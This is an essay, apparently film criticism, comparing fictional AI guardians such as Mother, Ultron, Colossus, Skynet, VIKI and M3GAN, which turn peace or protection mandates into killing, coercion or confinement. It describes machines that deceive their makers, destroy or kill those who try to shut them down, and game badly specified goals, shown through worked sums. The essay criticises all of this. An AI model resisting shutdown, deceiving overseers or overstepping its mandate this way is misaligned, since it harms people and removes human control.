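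Mother and Daughter seem to have swapped roles. Mother defends equality here, though she has killed a seven-year-old for a low mark. Daughter wants to know the patients' characters before she saves them, but she will soon open the airlock to a bleeding stranger she knows nothing about. Her worry that the people she saves might do greater harm later is also a small-scale version of Mother's whole case against the human race.

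In the draft, Daughter answers that a murderer shouldn't have the same rights as a doctor. In Green's shooting script, Mother's question also mentions "intrinsic value", and Daughter jokes that she did believe in that last month, "when you were teaching Kant". Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. If Kant is right, Mother's fourth step fails however good the replacements are.

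Two reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from this lesson. Ramji (2019), in *I Am Mother*, a review from the Sundance festival, credits Kant's teaching with leading Mother to see that it had to destroy its creators to elevate them. Travis thinks that Mother lives by Bentham's axiom and that Daughter, despite her joking, is the Kantian. Travis is much closer to being right. When Kant said to treat "humanity" always as an end and never merely as a means, he meant the humanity in each person. Keeping a woman alive only as long as she is useful is a clear case of treating her merely as a means. Ramji's reading could perhaps be defended by supposing that Mother took "humanity" to mean the species and so misread Kant's rule as an instruction to protect it.

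### A sum that Mother passes

A constructed example shows why the argument can still tempt people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that humanity will die out with probability *p* if Mother leaves it alone, and that this would prevent a trillion future lives. Killing everyone and starting again costs 8 billion lives for certain and saves *p* times a trillion on average. It comes out ahead when

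*p* × 1,000,000,000,000 > 8,000,000,000

which means when *p* is above 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. A risk of one in 125 would be enough. If the future might hold ten trillion lives, the threshold falls to 0.08 per cent, so the larger the future Mother imagines, the less evidence it needs before it kills everybody now alive.

That looks like a reason to distrust the sum as a justification for violence, though not necessarily to reject it entirely. The same arithmetic could support spending a lot of money on watching for asteroids. People can accept that use and still deny that the sum justifies killing, because nobody has a claim to the asteroid budget comparable to the claim each of us has to our own life.

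The sum is also incomplete on its own terms, because it leaves out the chance that the new start fails and any alternative besides doing nothing. In the table, *p* is 20 per cent, any extinction would come after everyone now alive has died of something else, and milder measures that kill nobody would halve the risk. The figures are the average number of future lives minus the number of people Mother kills, in billions.

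| Option | New start always works | New start works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alone, with no embryos stored | 800 | 800 |
| Halve the risk by milder means | 900 | 900 |
| Kill everyone and start again | 992 | 892 |
| Store embryos and use them only if humanity dies out | 1,000 | 980 |

Killing everyone beats doing nothing in both columns, but it loses to the milder measures once the new start can fail, and it loses to the last option in both columns. It would lose to the last option whatever the value of *p*, provided the bunker is as likely to work after a disaster of humanity's own making as after Mother's. The last option gives the existing humanity a chance and keeps the embryos in case that fails, while Mother's plan has only the embryos.

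Mother had told Daughter that its job was to wait, as a fail-safe for use after an extinction. By its own account, then, Mother killed eight billion people to solve a problem that it could already solve by waiting.

### Testing the premises

Everything we know about the risk comes from Mother. It calls the failure of the species inevitable, which amounts to setting *p* at 100 per cent, but gives no evidence. The wars it described to Daughter may have happened, but Mother could equally have caused the explosions in the opening scene. By the time of the confession, it has lied about the air, the other robots and the bullet. It has also made its forecast untestable, since nobody can now wait to see whether humanity would have survived. In the draft it adds, "Eventually, I would have been alone," which is another reason to doubt the forecast, because its fear of being left alone may have biased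 its reasoning.

There is also no sign that Mother tried anything milder. Its robots can defeat every army on Earth, and in the draft they also grow corn and replant forests, so Mother could presumably have destroyed the weapons and spared the people. If, as the third premise holds, upbringing is what goes wrong with humans, a newborn outside the bunker is no worse than an embryo inside it, and Mother could have taken in as many babies as it could manage. The stranger says she has seen the robots "torching babies". Killing babies does not help the species even on Mother's theory, and it is hard to reconcile with minimising pain.

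Mother's record as a parent is mixed. She killed the second child, and if the stranger is the first, APx01, that child grew up to lie to Daughter and hold a blade to her throat. Mother points to the stranger as proof of how dangerous the old kind of human is, but if Mother raised her, the stranger's behavior is evidence about Mother's parenting instead. Daughter is brave and kind, but she does several of her best deeds by disobeying, such as hiding the stranger from Mother and refusing to escape without her brother.

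In the draft, Daughter confronts Mother about replacing its children, accusing it of murdering those who "didn't measure up". Mother answers that losing them was unfortunate, but that Daughter is "the product of their sacrifice". "Sacrifice" would describe the doctor in the lesson giving up her own organs, but not a seven-year-old girl who fails a test and is put into an incinerator. Philosophy Talk's *#FrancisOnFilm*, a philosopher's note on the film, asks whether we should want ideal mothering, or whether the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott was right to prefer mothering that is "good enough". Mother tells Daughter that the exam tests its own competence more than hers. This sounds reassuring, but a child who fails is killed, whereas a good-enough parent who falls short goes on raising the same child.

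Mother may not fully believe that one human can replace another either. When the stranger threatens to cut Daughter's throat, Mother waits longer than any human mother could, according to the stage direction, and then opens the airlock. If it did fully believe this, it could have let the girl die and thawed APx04. It may have opened the airlock because it loves her, or because it didn't want to repeat seventeen years of work.

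Travis reads the film as affirming the worth of the unborn, since Daughter calls the embryos her brothers and sisters and the camera shows tiny limbs and faces. Suppose each embryo already has the full value of a person. There are 63,000 embryos, or about one for every 127,000 people in a population of 8 billion. The same principle gives all those people equal worth, whatever their size or stage of development, so it is a stronger argument against what Mother did than most other principles are.

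Finally, nobody gave Mother the right to decide. When it asks for the right choice during the lesson, Daughter replies, "According to whom?", which is the best question anyone asks in the scene. A doctor who wants to use a patient's body has to ask the patient. Mother could have told humanity what it feared and listened to the answer, but it preferred to trust its own judgement, and in the draft it boasts that humans lacked the forethought to conceive of anything like Daughter. Even a correct forecast would have been a reason to warn people, and the mandate to care for them does not obviously include permission to overrule them all.

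### The best case for Mother

A defender of Mother could change the facts and suppose that the catastrophe was certain and close, that it would have ruined the bunker as well as the planet, and that every warning had failed. Everyone alive would then have been about to die anyway, so acting early would have taken only the short time they had left, while waiting would have left no future at all. The doctor's lesson would also fit much better, because living humanity would be a patient who is past saving and whose death can save others. Mother also seems to want nothing for itself. It spends decades working for people who do not exist yet, and it gives up the bunker to Daughter when she asks. Ramji takes Daughter's return for her brother as proof that the training worked, and contrasts her with a stranger who prays, keeps crosses in her home and looks out for herself.

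In that situation the choice would be dreadful, and someone who chose as Mother did might deserve some sympathy. But all of those facts would have to be true, and the film establishes none of them. What it does show suggests otherwise. In the draft, the surface is burnt forest and craters of ash, so the extinction Mother carried out was hardly less destructive than the one it says it feared. People with a year to live also still have a claim on that year, and they might have spent it looking for a way out that Mother had missed.

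The killing also goes on after the emergency is over. At the end of the draft, the stranger is alone in a lorry trailer with her dog and her sketchbook. She can't start a war, and she is not raising anyone badly. A robot speaking with Mother's voice comes in, and the next time we see it, its arms are dripping with blood. In the film, the door closes and we don't see what follows. The stranger did threaten Daughter earlier, but the two are now far apart, and she tells the robot that she was never going to hurt the girl. The species no longer needs her, but her death isn't useful to it, whatever the value of *p*.

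### Why this is not the paperclip story

*I Am Mother* may remind viewers of the paperclip thought experiment, which comes up as a college joke in *M3GAN 2.0*. In that story, a machine wipes out humanity because people are in the way, or because their atoms would make more paperclips. Mother is partly like that machine. Both pursue one goal with great competence, treat everything else as a means, and deceive anyone who might interfere.

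But the paperclip machine's goal is deliberately trivial, to show that intelligence does not bring good values with it and that a very capable machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. People matter to it only as obstacles or raw material. Mother's goal is entirely about people, and many humans have devoted their lives to something similar. Mother reads Bentham, claps at ballet practice and worries about whether its child is happy. No one could reason with the paperclip machine about whether the clips were worth it, but Daughter and Mother share enough values to argue, and Daughter persuades Mother to let her raise the family herself.

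Mother also needs a different fix from the machine in the paperclip story. The obvious fix for that machine is to tell it to care about humanity. Mother's makers apparently did tell it that, but they would have needed to add that they meant the people alive at the time.

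## Peace as a goal and extinction as the means: Avengers: Age of Ultron

Ultron takes its mandate from "Peace in our time," a remark Tony Stark makes to a friend in a laboratory. The remark refers to people only through the word "our," whereas the mandate in *I Am Mother* mentions humanity explicitly.

Stark has reason to be frightened, because in the first Avengers film he carried a nuclear missile through a portal above New York and saw an alien army on the other side. Near the start of *Age of Ultron*, the Avengers raid a laboratory in Sokovia, an invented country in Eastern Europe, to recover an alien sceptre. Wanda Maximoff, who can manipulate people's minds and blames Stark for her parents' deaths, makes him see the aliens coming back. She then lets him take the sceptre because she expects his fear to destroy him.

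Stark discovers that the gem in the sceptre contains something like a working mind. He wants to use it to finish Ultron, the program he had never managed to build for his armed robots. In a novelisation on the reading site Zhangyue, with dialogue close to the film's, he pitches the idea to Bruce Banner by asking what would happen if the next aliens to turn up couldn't get "past the bouncer". Banner replies that the only threat to the world would then be people.

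Banner is joking, but he has noticed a problem. A bouncer deals with whoever is trying to get in, and can do that job perfectly while the guests inside fight each other. A machine that has to bring peace must deal with the guests too. Stark moves from the first job to the second in a few sentences. He sees "a suit of armor around the world", in the wording given by the study-guide site Shmoop, which would protect against threats from outside, but then he starts the download and talks about peace.

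Descriptions of the Ultron program mostly cover its first job, defending the Earth. Theme Ontology's *Avengers*, an entry in a catalogue of story themes, says the program was meant to defend the planet from extraterrestrial threats. Marvel's *Ultron*, the studio's profile, says robot sentries would take on cataclysmic threats so that nobody would need the Avengers. Neither mentions ending human conflict, the task Ultron adopts.

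### Ultron's first minutes

Stark is getting ready for a party when Ultron wakes, so JARVIS, the program that runs his house and much of his business, has to explain to Ultron what it is. JARVIS calls Ultron a global peacekeeping initiative. In the novelisation, Ultron interrupts to ask where its body is, and complains that being without one feels wrong. It looks up Stark and then the Avengers. It then plays a recording of Stark saying "Peace in our time" and races through images of war until it finds them "too much". JARVIS, which has already suggested a brief shutdown, now tries to call Stark. Ultron says it is there to help and tears JARVIS apart.

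Gemma gives M3GAN an order, but Stark never gives Ultron one. Stark makes a stray remark, not knowing that Ultron will treat it as its whole purpose. An essay in Conciliar Post (2015) describes Ultron's mission as "defined only in sound-bites".

Ultron interrupts the party in a body made of spare robot parts, calls the Avengers killers and announces that it is on a mission. When Natasha Romanoff asks what mission, it repeats Stark's phrase. It tells the Avengers that they want to protect the world but don't want it to change. It then says "There's only one path to peace" and names that path as "the Avengers' extinction". TV Tropes and Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Attack on Avengers Tower* transcribe these lines in the same words. At this point Ultron proposes to kill only the Avengers, though later retellings often extend the threat to the whole human race.

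Ultron seems to reason that the world would be more peaceful without the Avengers because they are present at one battle after another. This is like trying to prevent fires by getting rid of the fire brigade. According to the wiki, the battles Ultron looks up include the one in New York, which the aliens started. Without the Avengers, that battle would have been shorter because the aliens would have won.

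Ultron recruits Wanda and her twin brother Pietro, buys a very strong metal called vibranium from an arms dealer, and forces the scientist Helen Cho to build it a new body in Seoul. As Ultron moves into this body, Wanda reads its mind, sees the end of humanity and deserts with her brother. The Avengers capture the body, which becomes the android Vision. Ultron returns to Sokovia, where it has built a machine to lift a large piece of a city into the sky and drop it like a meteor. It had also tried to get nuclear launch codes, but JARVIS had survived in hiding and kept changing them.

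### Chamberlain's phrase

Stark's phrase, "peace in our time", is a common misquotation of the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain. On 30 September 1938, Chamberlain flew home from Munich, where he had agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the German-speaking areas of Czechoslovakia. He told a crowd outside 10 Downing Street that he had brought back peace with honour, and added, "I believe it is peace for our time," according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Chamberlain's "Peace for Our Time" Speech*. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, warns that people often misstate the phrase, and a history sourcebook from Fordham University prints it with "in".

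The mistake is easy to make because "peace in our time" is much older. In the Anglican Book of Common Prayer, the priest says, "Give peace in our time, O Lord," and the congregation replies that only God fights for them. The exchange suits Stark, who is trying to build something that will fight on everyone's behalf.

An edition of Chamberlain's speeches from Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2020) prints the words he spoke at Downing Street under the heading "Light after Darkness". German troops entered Prague the following March, and Britain was at war within a year of the speech. The phrase has since suggested self-congratulation shortly before a catastrophe. Stark follows it with "Imagine that," a day or so before Ultron, his peacekeeping program, attacks his friends.

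The comparison with Chamberlain is limited, because Chamberlain gave way to a man with an army, while Stark wants a force so strong that nobody will ever have to give way again. He already thought this way in *Iron Man* (2008), when he still made weapons. In a transcript held by the University of Auckland, he tells a reporter that he'll turn to building hospitals "the day weapons are no longer needed to keep the peace". Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Earth's Mightiest Monsters* (2015) traces his change since then from a man who shirked responsibility to one who takes on all of it. But he still expects peace to come from having the best weapons.

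Stark resembles Chamberlain more closely in whom he excludes. Czechoslovakia had no seat at Munich, and Stark tells Banner that they don't have time for a "City Hall debate" with the other Avengers. Later he defends himself by saying that the team fights to end the fight and go home. Steve Rogers (Captain America) answers that innocent people die every time someone tries to win a war before it starts, an exchange Shmoop includes among the film's lines on justice. Stark might have heard that objection in time if he had consulted the team.

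### Counting quarrels

Suppose that Ultron measures peace by the absence of conflict, and that conflict means a quarrel between two people. In a group of *n* people, each person could quarrel with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible quarrels is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Six Avengers form 15 pairs who could fight each other, and eight billion people form about 32 billion billion. A world without people has no such pairs, so by this measure it is perfectly peaceful.

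Under the formula, killing removes more possible quarrels than mediation does long before *n* reaches zero, because each death removes every pair that included the dead person. In a world of eight billion people, one murder removes almost eight billion possible quarrels, while permanently reconciling two neighbours removes one.

Most pairs never quarrel, so it would be fairer to count actual quarrels. Suppose 4 per cent of pairs in a village of 100 people quarrel each year.

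| Policy | People | Possible pairs | Quarrels a year | Pairs at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the village alone | 100 | 4,950 | 198 | 4,752 |
| Mediate, and halve the rate of quarrels | 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |
| Kill half the villagers | 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 1,176 |
| Kill everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making everyone in a village half as quarrelsome halves the number of quarrels, but killing half the villagers cuts it by about three-quarters, because only about a quarter of the pairs who could quarrel remain. A machine whose goal is to minimize quarrels would choose to kill, especially if it is better at engineering than at mediation.

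Ultron could hardly ignore that killing people is itself a conflict. If each killing counts as one quarrel, killing all 100 villagers adds 100 quarrels. Mediation still leaves 99 quarrels a year, so its total passes 100 early in the second year. If each killing counts as a thousand quarrels, mediation takes about a thousand years to reach the higher total. A machine that adds up all future quarrels will therefore kill the villagers, whatever finite penalty it sets for killing them. Ultron reads the word "peace" very literally but ignores the rest of the phrase, "in our time", which could have saved them. If the machine counted only the next eighty years, mediation would leave 7,920 quarrels, while the killings would count as 100,000.

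Peace is a relation between people, so both sides have to be alive. Immanuel Kant opened *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) with a joke about this, a Dutch innkeeper's sign that had the words "perpetual peace" and a picture of a graveyard. The last column of the table counts peace between living people, and by that measure killing everybody is the worst policy available and mediation is the best.

Counting the pairs at peace isn't quite what we want either. A village of 200 people has 19,900 pairs, and if half of them quarrelled, 9,950 would still be at peace, about twice as many as in a village of 100 where nobody ever quarrels. Measuring the *share* of pairs at peace avoids this, and gives an empty village no score because there are no pairs to divide by. But a machine could still get a perfect share by killing everyone except two good friends. It is hard to find a formula for peace that a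 sufficiently ruthless machine couldn't exploit. When people ask for peace, they assume that everyone will be alive to enjoy it, and Ultron's makers needed to state that separately.

*What If Ultron Won* (2021) reviews an episode of the animated series *What If...?* that takes the measure to its limit. Ultron gets its new body, kills Thor, the Hulk and Stark, and destroys the planet with nuclear weapons. "At last… peace," it says. Then the alien warlord Thanos arrives looking for the gem. If Ultron counts itself, his arrival raises *n* from one to two, so one quarrel becomes possible, and the two fight.

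### Evolution and Noah

So far, Ultron's killing follows from a badly measured goal, but some of what it says does not fit that goal. In its first speech it asks how humanity can be saved "if it's not allowed to evolve". It later promises Pietro that the human race will have every opportunity to improve. When Pietro asks what happens if humans don't, Ultron replies, "Ask Noah," a line that Shmoop calls "a tad… disconcerting".

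In the Bible, Noah's ark carries eight people, who make 28 pairs, so such a flood would not bring Ultron's measure down to zero. The first murder in Genesis happens when the story has named only four people. Ultron should leave no survivors if it wants peace in the sense of silence, but it needs some if it wants people to improve. Its plan for the city can't serve both aims, and by the end it has apparently given up on the second, because it tells the Avengers that the only thing living in the world will be metal.

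The argument from evolution is also bad biology. Natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants in the conditions of the time. After a meteor, that might mean people who live far from the impact or who have stored food and a gun. Nothing about the disaster would select for kindness, and a long famine could well select against it.

### Obedient machine or rebellious son

Ultron's arguments change, so its mandate may be a pretext. The Avengers keep comparing Ultron to Stark's child, and it behaves much like one. When the arms dealer Klaue says that it sounds like Stark, Ultron cuts off his arm, then apologises, and shouts that Stark is "a sickness". Stark calls it "junior" and says it will break its old man's heart, and Ultron replies, "If I have to." TV Tropes lists these scenes under headings such as "Daddy Issues".

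James Spader, who plays Ultron, told The Christian Science Monitor (2015) that the director, Joss Whedon, wanted the character to be "incredibly immature", like "a powerful teenager". According to Marvel's profile, Ultron came partly from Stark's brain patterns. It also likes a song from Disney's *Pinocchio* about having no strings, which PopMatters' *Deconstructing the Avengers* treats as central to the character. A machine that cared only about its task would have no reason to celebrate being free of the people who assigned it.

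Ultron's wish for a better body is weaker evidence of a motive outside its mandate, because a strong body is useful for almost any purpose, including peacekeeping. But as TV Tropes notes, Ultron keeps choosing the human shape, which is a poor design for a machine that could take any form. It also asks about a body before it has looked at any wars. This suggests that the wish is its own.

The attack on JARVIS is harder to interpret. Banner points out afterwards that Ultron could have absorbed JARVIS instead, and says in the later chapter of the novelisation on Zhangyue, "This isn't strategy. This is rage." But Rogers has just observed that JARVIS would have shut Ultron down, and JARVIS later keeps the nuclear codes out of Ultron's reach. Ultron therefore had a good reason to want JARVIS gone, whether or not it was also angry.

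There is also evidence that Ultron means what it says about peace. Christianity Today's review (2015) describes it as the product of "the absolute worst interpretation" of Stark's desire to protect the world, which makes Ultron mistaken but sincere. According to TV Tropes, in the early raids it kills only people who resist, and it pays Klaue a fortune for metal it could have stolen. Ultron also has little reason to offer a pretext when it first plays Stark's phrase and recoils from the pictures of war, since only JARVIS is there and Ultron is hardly trying to win JARVIS over.

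Later Ultron has many people to persuade, and it gives different listeners different reasons. It talks to the Avengers about peace and to the twins about their grievance. When Wanda asks whether it has come to end the Avengers, it says, "I've come to save the world. But also... yeah," a line that Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)* records. In Sokovia it tells the Avengers that the Earth "will crack with the weight of your failure". Whose failure the extinction was wouldn't matter if Ultron wanted only peace, so by then it seems to want the dead as evidence against Stark and his friends.

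An essay in *Conciliar Post* connects the two motives by treating Ultron as a child whose father, Stark, has given it a task that nobody could complete. Ultron is ashamed of failing and turns that shame into anger at Stark. The essay cites the scene with the twins in which Ultron says that people create smaller people and briefly can't remember the word "children". On this account, the mandate leads to killing because Ultron can't fulfil it, not because Ultron has concluded that killing is the way to peace, so a task it could complete might never have made it violent.

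This reading fits the early scenes well, because Ultron finds the history of war too much to bear before it says anything hostile about Stark. It is less convincing about the city. A child who hates his father may want to smash something his father loves, but lifting a city takes days of patient engineering, and Ultron has an argument for every stage of it. The mandate probably motivates Ultron at first and gradually becomes its excuse. That would be a change of goal, but a much slower one than M3GAN's, and no line of dialogue marks it.

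### A mandate added to an old grudge

The character's history helps explain why the film has both motives. The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced Ultron in Marvel's comics in 1968, with no peacekeeping task. The scientist Hank Pym builds it while "experimenting in high-intelligence robotics", according to Marvel Database. It becomes sentient, rebels, and hypnotises Pym into forgetting that it exists. TV Tropes adds that Pym had modelled it on his own brain patterns, and that it developed an Oedipus complex about him and his partner, Janet. Ultron's grudge against its creator is therefore older than its peacekeeping task and did not originally depend on it.

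Parts of the film's story had appeared in earlier versions. In the cartoon *Next Avengers*, Stark invented Ultron, and in the series *The Avengers: Earth's Mightiest Heroes*, Ultron believed that genocide would lead to a better world. Zehr (2015), in *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describes later Ultrons in the comics that want to bring peace and order to the universe by eliminating all other intelligent life.

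Whedon's film adds a peacekeeping mandate to a character who had killed people in the comics for decades without one. This may be why the mandate explains the beginning of the story much better than the end, when Ultron has become more like the villain comics readers already knew. The character's history doesn't prove that the mandate is a pretext within the film, since a new version of a character can have new motives.

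### What scientists and philosophers made of it in 2015

The film came out when public worry about AI was fairly new. Writing in Discover on its American release date, Zehr cited recent warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and Musk's $10 million gift for AI safety research. Zehr's main example of a machine that learned for itself was a Google DeepMind program that played old video games. It performed above human level on more than half of the games tested, including Boxing and Robotank.

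The commentators disagreed about what sort of machine Ultron was, and so about what might have prevented the disaster. In *Building Ultron*, a neuroscientist's post for the site BrainFacts, Godwin (2015) writes that Ultron seizes on its protective task as "a green light to justify human extinction", which makes the task sound like a pretext. Godwin also suggests that perhaps people should bring up their AIs as carefully as their children, since JARVIS learned its ethics over many years in Stark's company. This is good advice if Ultron is like a neglected son, but if it is an obedient machine with a bad measure of peace, a careful upbringing would help only if it taught Ultron what people mean by peace.

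Zehr borrows a different remedy from the computer scientist Susan Epstein, who proposed building machines with deliberate gaps in their abilities so that they would have to keep working with people. Whether Ultron hated Stark or misunderstood peace, needing human help to run a robot factory could have kept him from endangering a city. Zehr admits that people would have to do more of the work, which Stark was trying to avoid.

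Godwin also thought Ultron far too easy to understand. A real superintelligence might have motives people couldn't follow, and it could wait for generations and nudge events along without "dramatic boss fights". *The Avengers* (Young, 2015), a blog post from the same day, complained that film-makers keep giving robots bad tempers and trouble with their fathers, which make no sense outside a biological struggle to survive, and that Ultron was worse than its predecessors. This is a fair criticism of the genre, but Ultron's temper is easier to explain than that of most film robots. If Ultron came partly from Stark's brain patterns, it could have picked up his temper along with his sense of humour.

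Raffaele Alberto Ventura's *Avengers*, a 2015 review in Philosophy Now, is gloomier about remedies. Ventura calls Ultron "insane and unstable" but is less interested in its reasoning than in Stark, who keeps using new technology to repair the damage done by the last. He takes this pattern from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that each technical solution has side effects that call for another. On this view, a better mandate would only have led to a different accident. That seems too pessimistic about a failure as specific as Ultron's, because a peacekeeper that also had to keep people alive would at least not have tried to kill them by dropping a city. But Ventura is right about Stark, who responds to Ultron by asking Banner to help him make another artificial mind to defeat it. Banner protests that they are caught in a loop, then helps him anyway.

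## Ruling and killing: what changed since the Cold War films

Film-makers gave a machine the job of ending war long before Ultron. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts a computer called Colossus in charge of its nuclear missiles. Colossus merges with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and takes over the world. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes its announcement: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." It kills thousands of people along the way but wants the rest alive, whereas Ultron ends up planning to kill everyone. Colossus offers the survivors "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead".

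Four more films help to test whether machines went from ruling people in Cold War films to getting rid of them in recent ones.

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), the alien Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot, Gort. A league of planets has given robots like Gort irrevocable power to punish aggression, and Klaatu warns that the robots will destroy the Earth if its people carry their wars into space.

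In *WarGames* (1983), many American missile officers fail to turn their launch keys during a drill, so the military hands the job to a computer called WOPR. A teenage hacker then starts what he thinks is a game. WOPR can't tell a simulation from a war, and it tries to win the game with real missiles.

Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war against all of humanity and hunts the survivors with robots. When it is losing, it sends one of the robots back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother.

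*I, Robot* (2004) came out between the Cold War films and the recent ones. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, decides that Asimov's First Law protects humanity as a whole, and sends the company's robots to confine people to their homes.

| Film and machine | Who commissions it | Ward | Announces or hides | Use of violence | Learns from | Does it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
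| *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, Gort | League of planets | Peace between planets | Klaatu announces the terms | Threat | Not stated | Leaves with the threat in force |
| *Colossus* | US government | A country, then world peace | Announces | Threat, backed by killings | Its program, surveillance and Guardian | Yes |
| *WarGames*, WOPR | US military | A country | Neither; mistakes a game for war | Retaliation | Simulated games | No, gives up |
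| *The Terminator*, Skynet | US military | A country | Attacks without warning | Removal | Not shown | Kills billions, then loses the war |
| *I, Robot*, VIKI | A robot firm | Humanity | Hides, then announces | Threat; kills some who resist | The Three Laws, reinterpreted | No |
| *Age of Ultron* | One inventor and a colleague | World peace | Announces some, hides the rest | Removal | Stark and archives of war | No |
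| *I Am Mother* | Unknown makers | The human species | Hides | Removal and replacement | Not shown | Largely |
| *M3GAN* | A toy firm's roboticist | One child | Hides | Removal of individuals | Cady, other adults and online searches | No |

### Who commissions the machine, and for whom

All four machines from before 1990 work for governments, counting a league of planets as a government. VIKI and M3GAN belong to companies, and Stark builds Ultron in his own tower, consulting only Banner. This is the clearest change in the table, although private firms also had a part in the earlier films. In *The Terminator*, the company Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet for the military. The computer maker Control Data lent the producers of *Colossus* $4.8 million worth of equipment, more than twice the film's budget, and its name is prominent on the machines.

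The government setting also appears in the words used in plot synopses. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to sort passages from the synopses of 113 films into six classes, based on which words tend to occur together. *Colossus* and *WarGames* belong to a class they named "institution", whose typical words include "soviet", "president" and "government". The *Terminator* films belong to "antagonist", whose typical words include "grab", "door" and "gun".

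*WarGames* and *The Terminator* came out only a year apart, so their dates can't explain why they fell into different classes. But the classes depend on what takes up most of a film's synopsis, which may not be the machine's reasoning. *The Terminator* is mostly a chase through Los Angeles, and viewers learn about Skynet only from a soldier from the future.

The machines' owners have changed more since the Cold War films than what the machines protect. Gort, Colossus and Ultron are all meant to protect some form of peace, so that purpose alone can't explain why Colossus rules people and Ultron tries to kill them.

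### Why Colossus announces its terms

Colossus sums up its policy as "Obey me and live, or disobey and die." *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide to film villains, praises this as an argument simple enough for humans. It is also a textbook case of coercion, which the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished from brute force in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Coercion means threatening to hurt people until they hand over what you want, rather than taking it by force.

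A little algebra shows what a threat needs in order to work. Suppose that obeying the machine costs a person *c* and that being killed counts as a loss of *h*. The machine kills people who disobey with probability *q*, and people who obey with probability *r*. Obeying is the better choice when

*c* < (*q* − *r*) × *h*

If *c* is 10, *h* is 1,000, *q* is 5 per cent and *r* is zero, the right-hand side is 50, which is more than *c*, so people should obey. If the machine also kills 4 per cent of the obedient, the right-hand side falls to 10, the same as *c*, and they have no reason to prefer obeying. A machine that means to kill everybody makes *q* and *r* equal, so nobody has a reason to obey. A machine that wants to rule must therefore spare the obedient and make sure that everyone knows the terms. One that wants to exterminate people gains little by announcing its plan and may lose the advantage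 of surprise.

Colossus mostly behaves as this account predicts. When programmers try to disable it, it has them shot outside their workplace and orders that their bodies stay there, where colleagues will see them, for 24 hours. M3GAN, by contrast, corrupts the video files. But Colossus also makes a bad mistake. When the two governments cut its link to Guardian, each machine launches a missile, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long critique of the computer's design on Sci-fi Interfaces, points out that the Russians were already trying to restore the link and ran out of time. Killing people who are trying to obey raises *r*, which weakens the next threat.

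*AI at war on screen* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) connects films about AI and conflict with struggles over proof, and who hides the evidence has changed since 1970. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Colossus kills openly and the governments cover up the deaths. The Americans say that a missile went off course in a test, and the Soviets say that a meteorite hit the town. M3GAN covers up its own killings, and Gemma has to find the proof.

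The contrast between open rulers and secret killers has exceptions on both sides. Colossus hardly hides its aims, but it lets the two governments believe that it hasn't noticed them fitting its missiles with fake detonators, then sets off two warheads as a lesson. Sci-fi Interfaces describes it as too powerful to need to hide and calls it "more of a brutal dictator" than a terrorist. The robot in *The Terminator* finds Sarah Connor by imitating her mother's voice on the telephone, much as M3GAN lures a dog by imitating its owner. VIKI keeps its plan secret until its robots are in people's homes, then tells everyone to stay indoors.

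### Doing without people

Colossus has missiles, but it depends on people for physical work. It sits inside a mountain, and Sci-fi Interfaces describes how people have to install its cameras and microphones and build the speaker it designs for itself. People will also have to build the larger computer it plans on Crete, which will displace the island's 500,000 inhabitants. After the executions, it names replacements for the dead programmers. It can do without any particular worker, but it still needs a workforce. Mother and Ultron have robots to build and fight for them, so threatening people would gain them little that they couldn't get for themselves.

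This suggests that a guardian machine turns to extermination only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to fulfil its mandate, as it interprets it, without the people now alive, and it must be able to work without their labour. Colossus meets only the first, since a dead world would also be free of war. VIKI meets only the second. It has an army of robots, but its law is about protecting humans, so it puts them under curfew, explaining, "You are so like children." Ultron meets both conditions, and so does Mother, because the embryos can replace everybody else.

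Skynet also meets both conditions, though perhaps not at the same time. According to the soldier in *The Terminator*, it kept some prisoners alive to load bodies into its disposal units, so it used human labour even during an extermination. Gort fits less well. It is powerful enough to destroy the Earth without help, and it threatens people because its makers chose that policy.

M3GAN's mandate requires it to keep only Cady alive, and the doll is strong enough to kill an adult. But it could not defeat the police, and it has no weapon like a missile to deter them. To continue killing, a small machine has to do so in secret, whatever decade the film is from.

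M3GAN plans to paralyse Gemma rather than kill her, which would keep her under the doll's control. This resembles Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots that must guard people from harm forbid them anything risky and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups Williamson's robots with Colossus and VIKI as machines whose goal is to end conflict by imprisoning humanity. M3GAN fits this group when it threatens to paralyse Gemma with a pen, though for most of the film it is closer to the machines that kill.

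Colossus is easier to defend than Mother because it keeps most people alive. Sci-fi Interfaces estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, and says that sacrificing a million to save another billion would look like "a fantastic rate of return" to a machine that thinks in numbers. Even at the lower estimate, the sacrifice would save 150 lives for each one lost. Colossus can also stop killing once people obey, while Mother has to kill billions before its plan can do any good.

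But even if a machine saves more lives than it takes, that doesn't show the killing was necessary. The same critique points out that people backed away from nuclear war without a dictator, through statesmanship, public education and the judgement of Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. In *WarGames*, released less than four months earlier, a scientist and two teenagers persuade the American command to wait and see whether any bombs land.

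### Learning and winning

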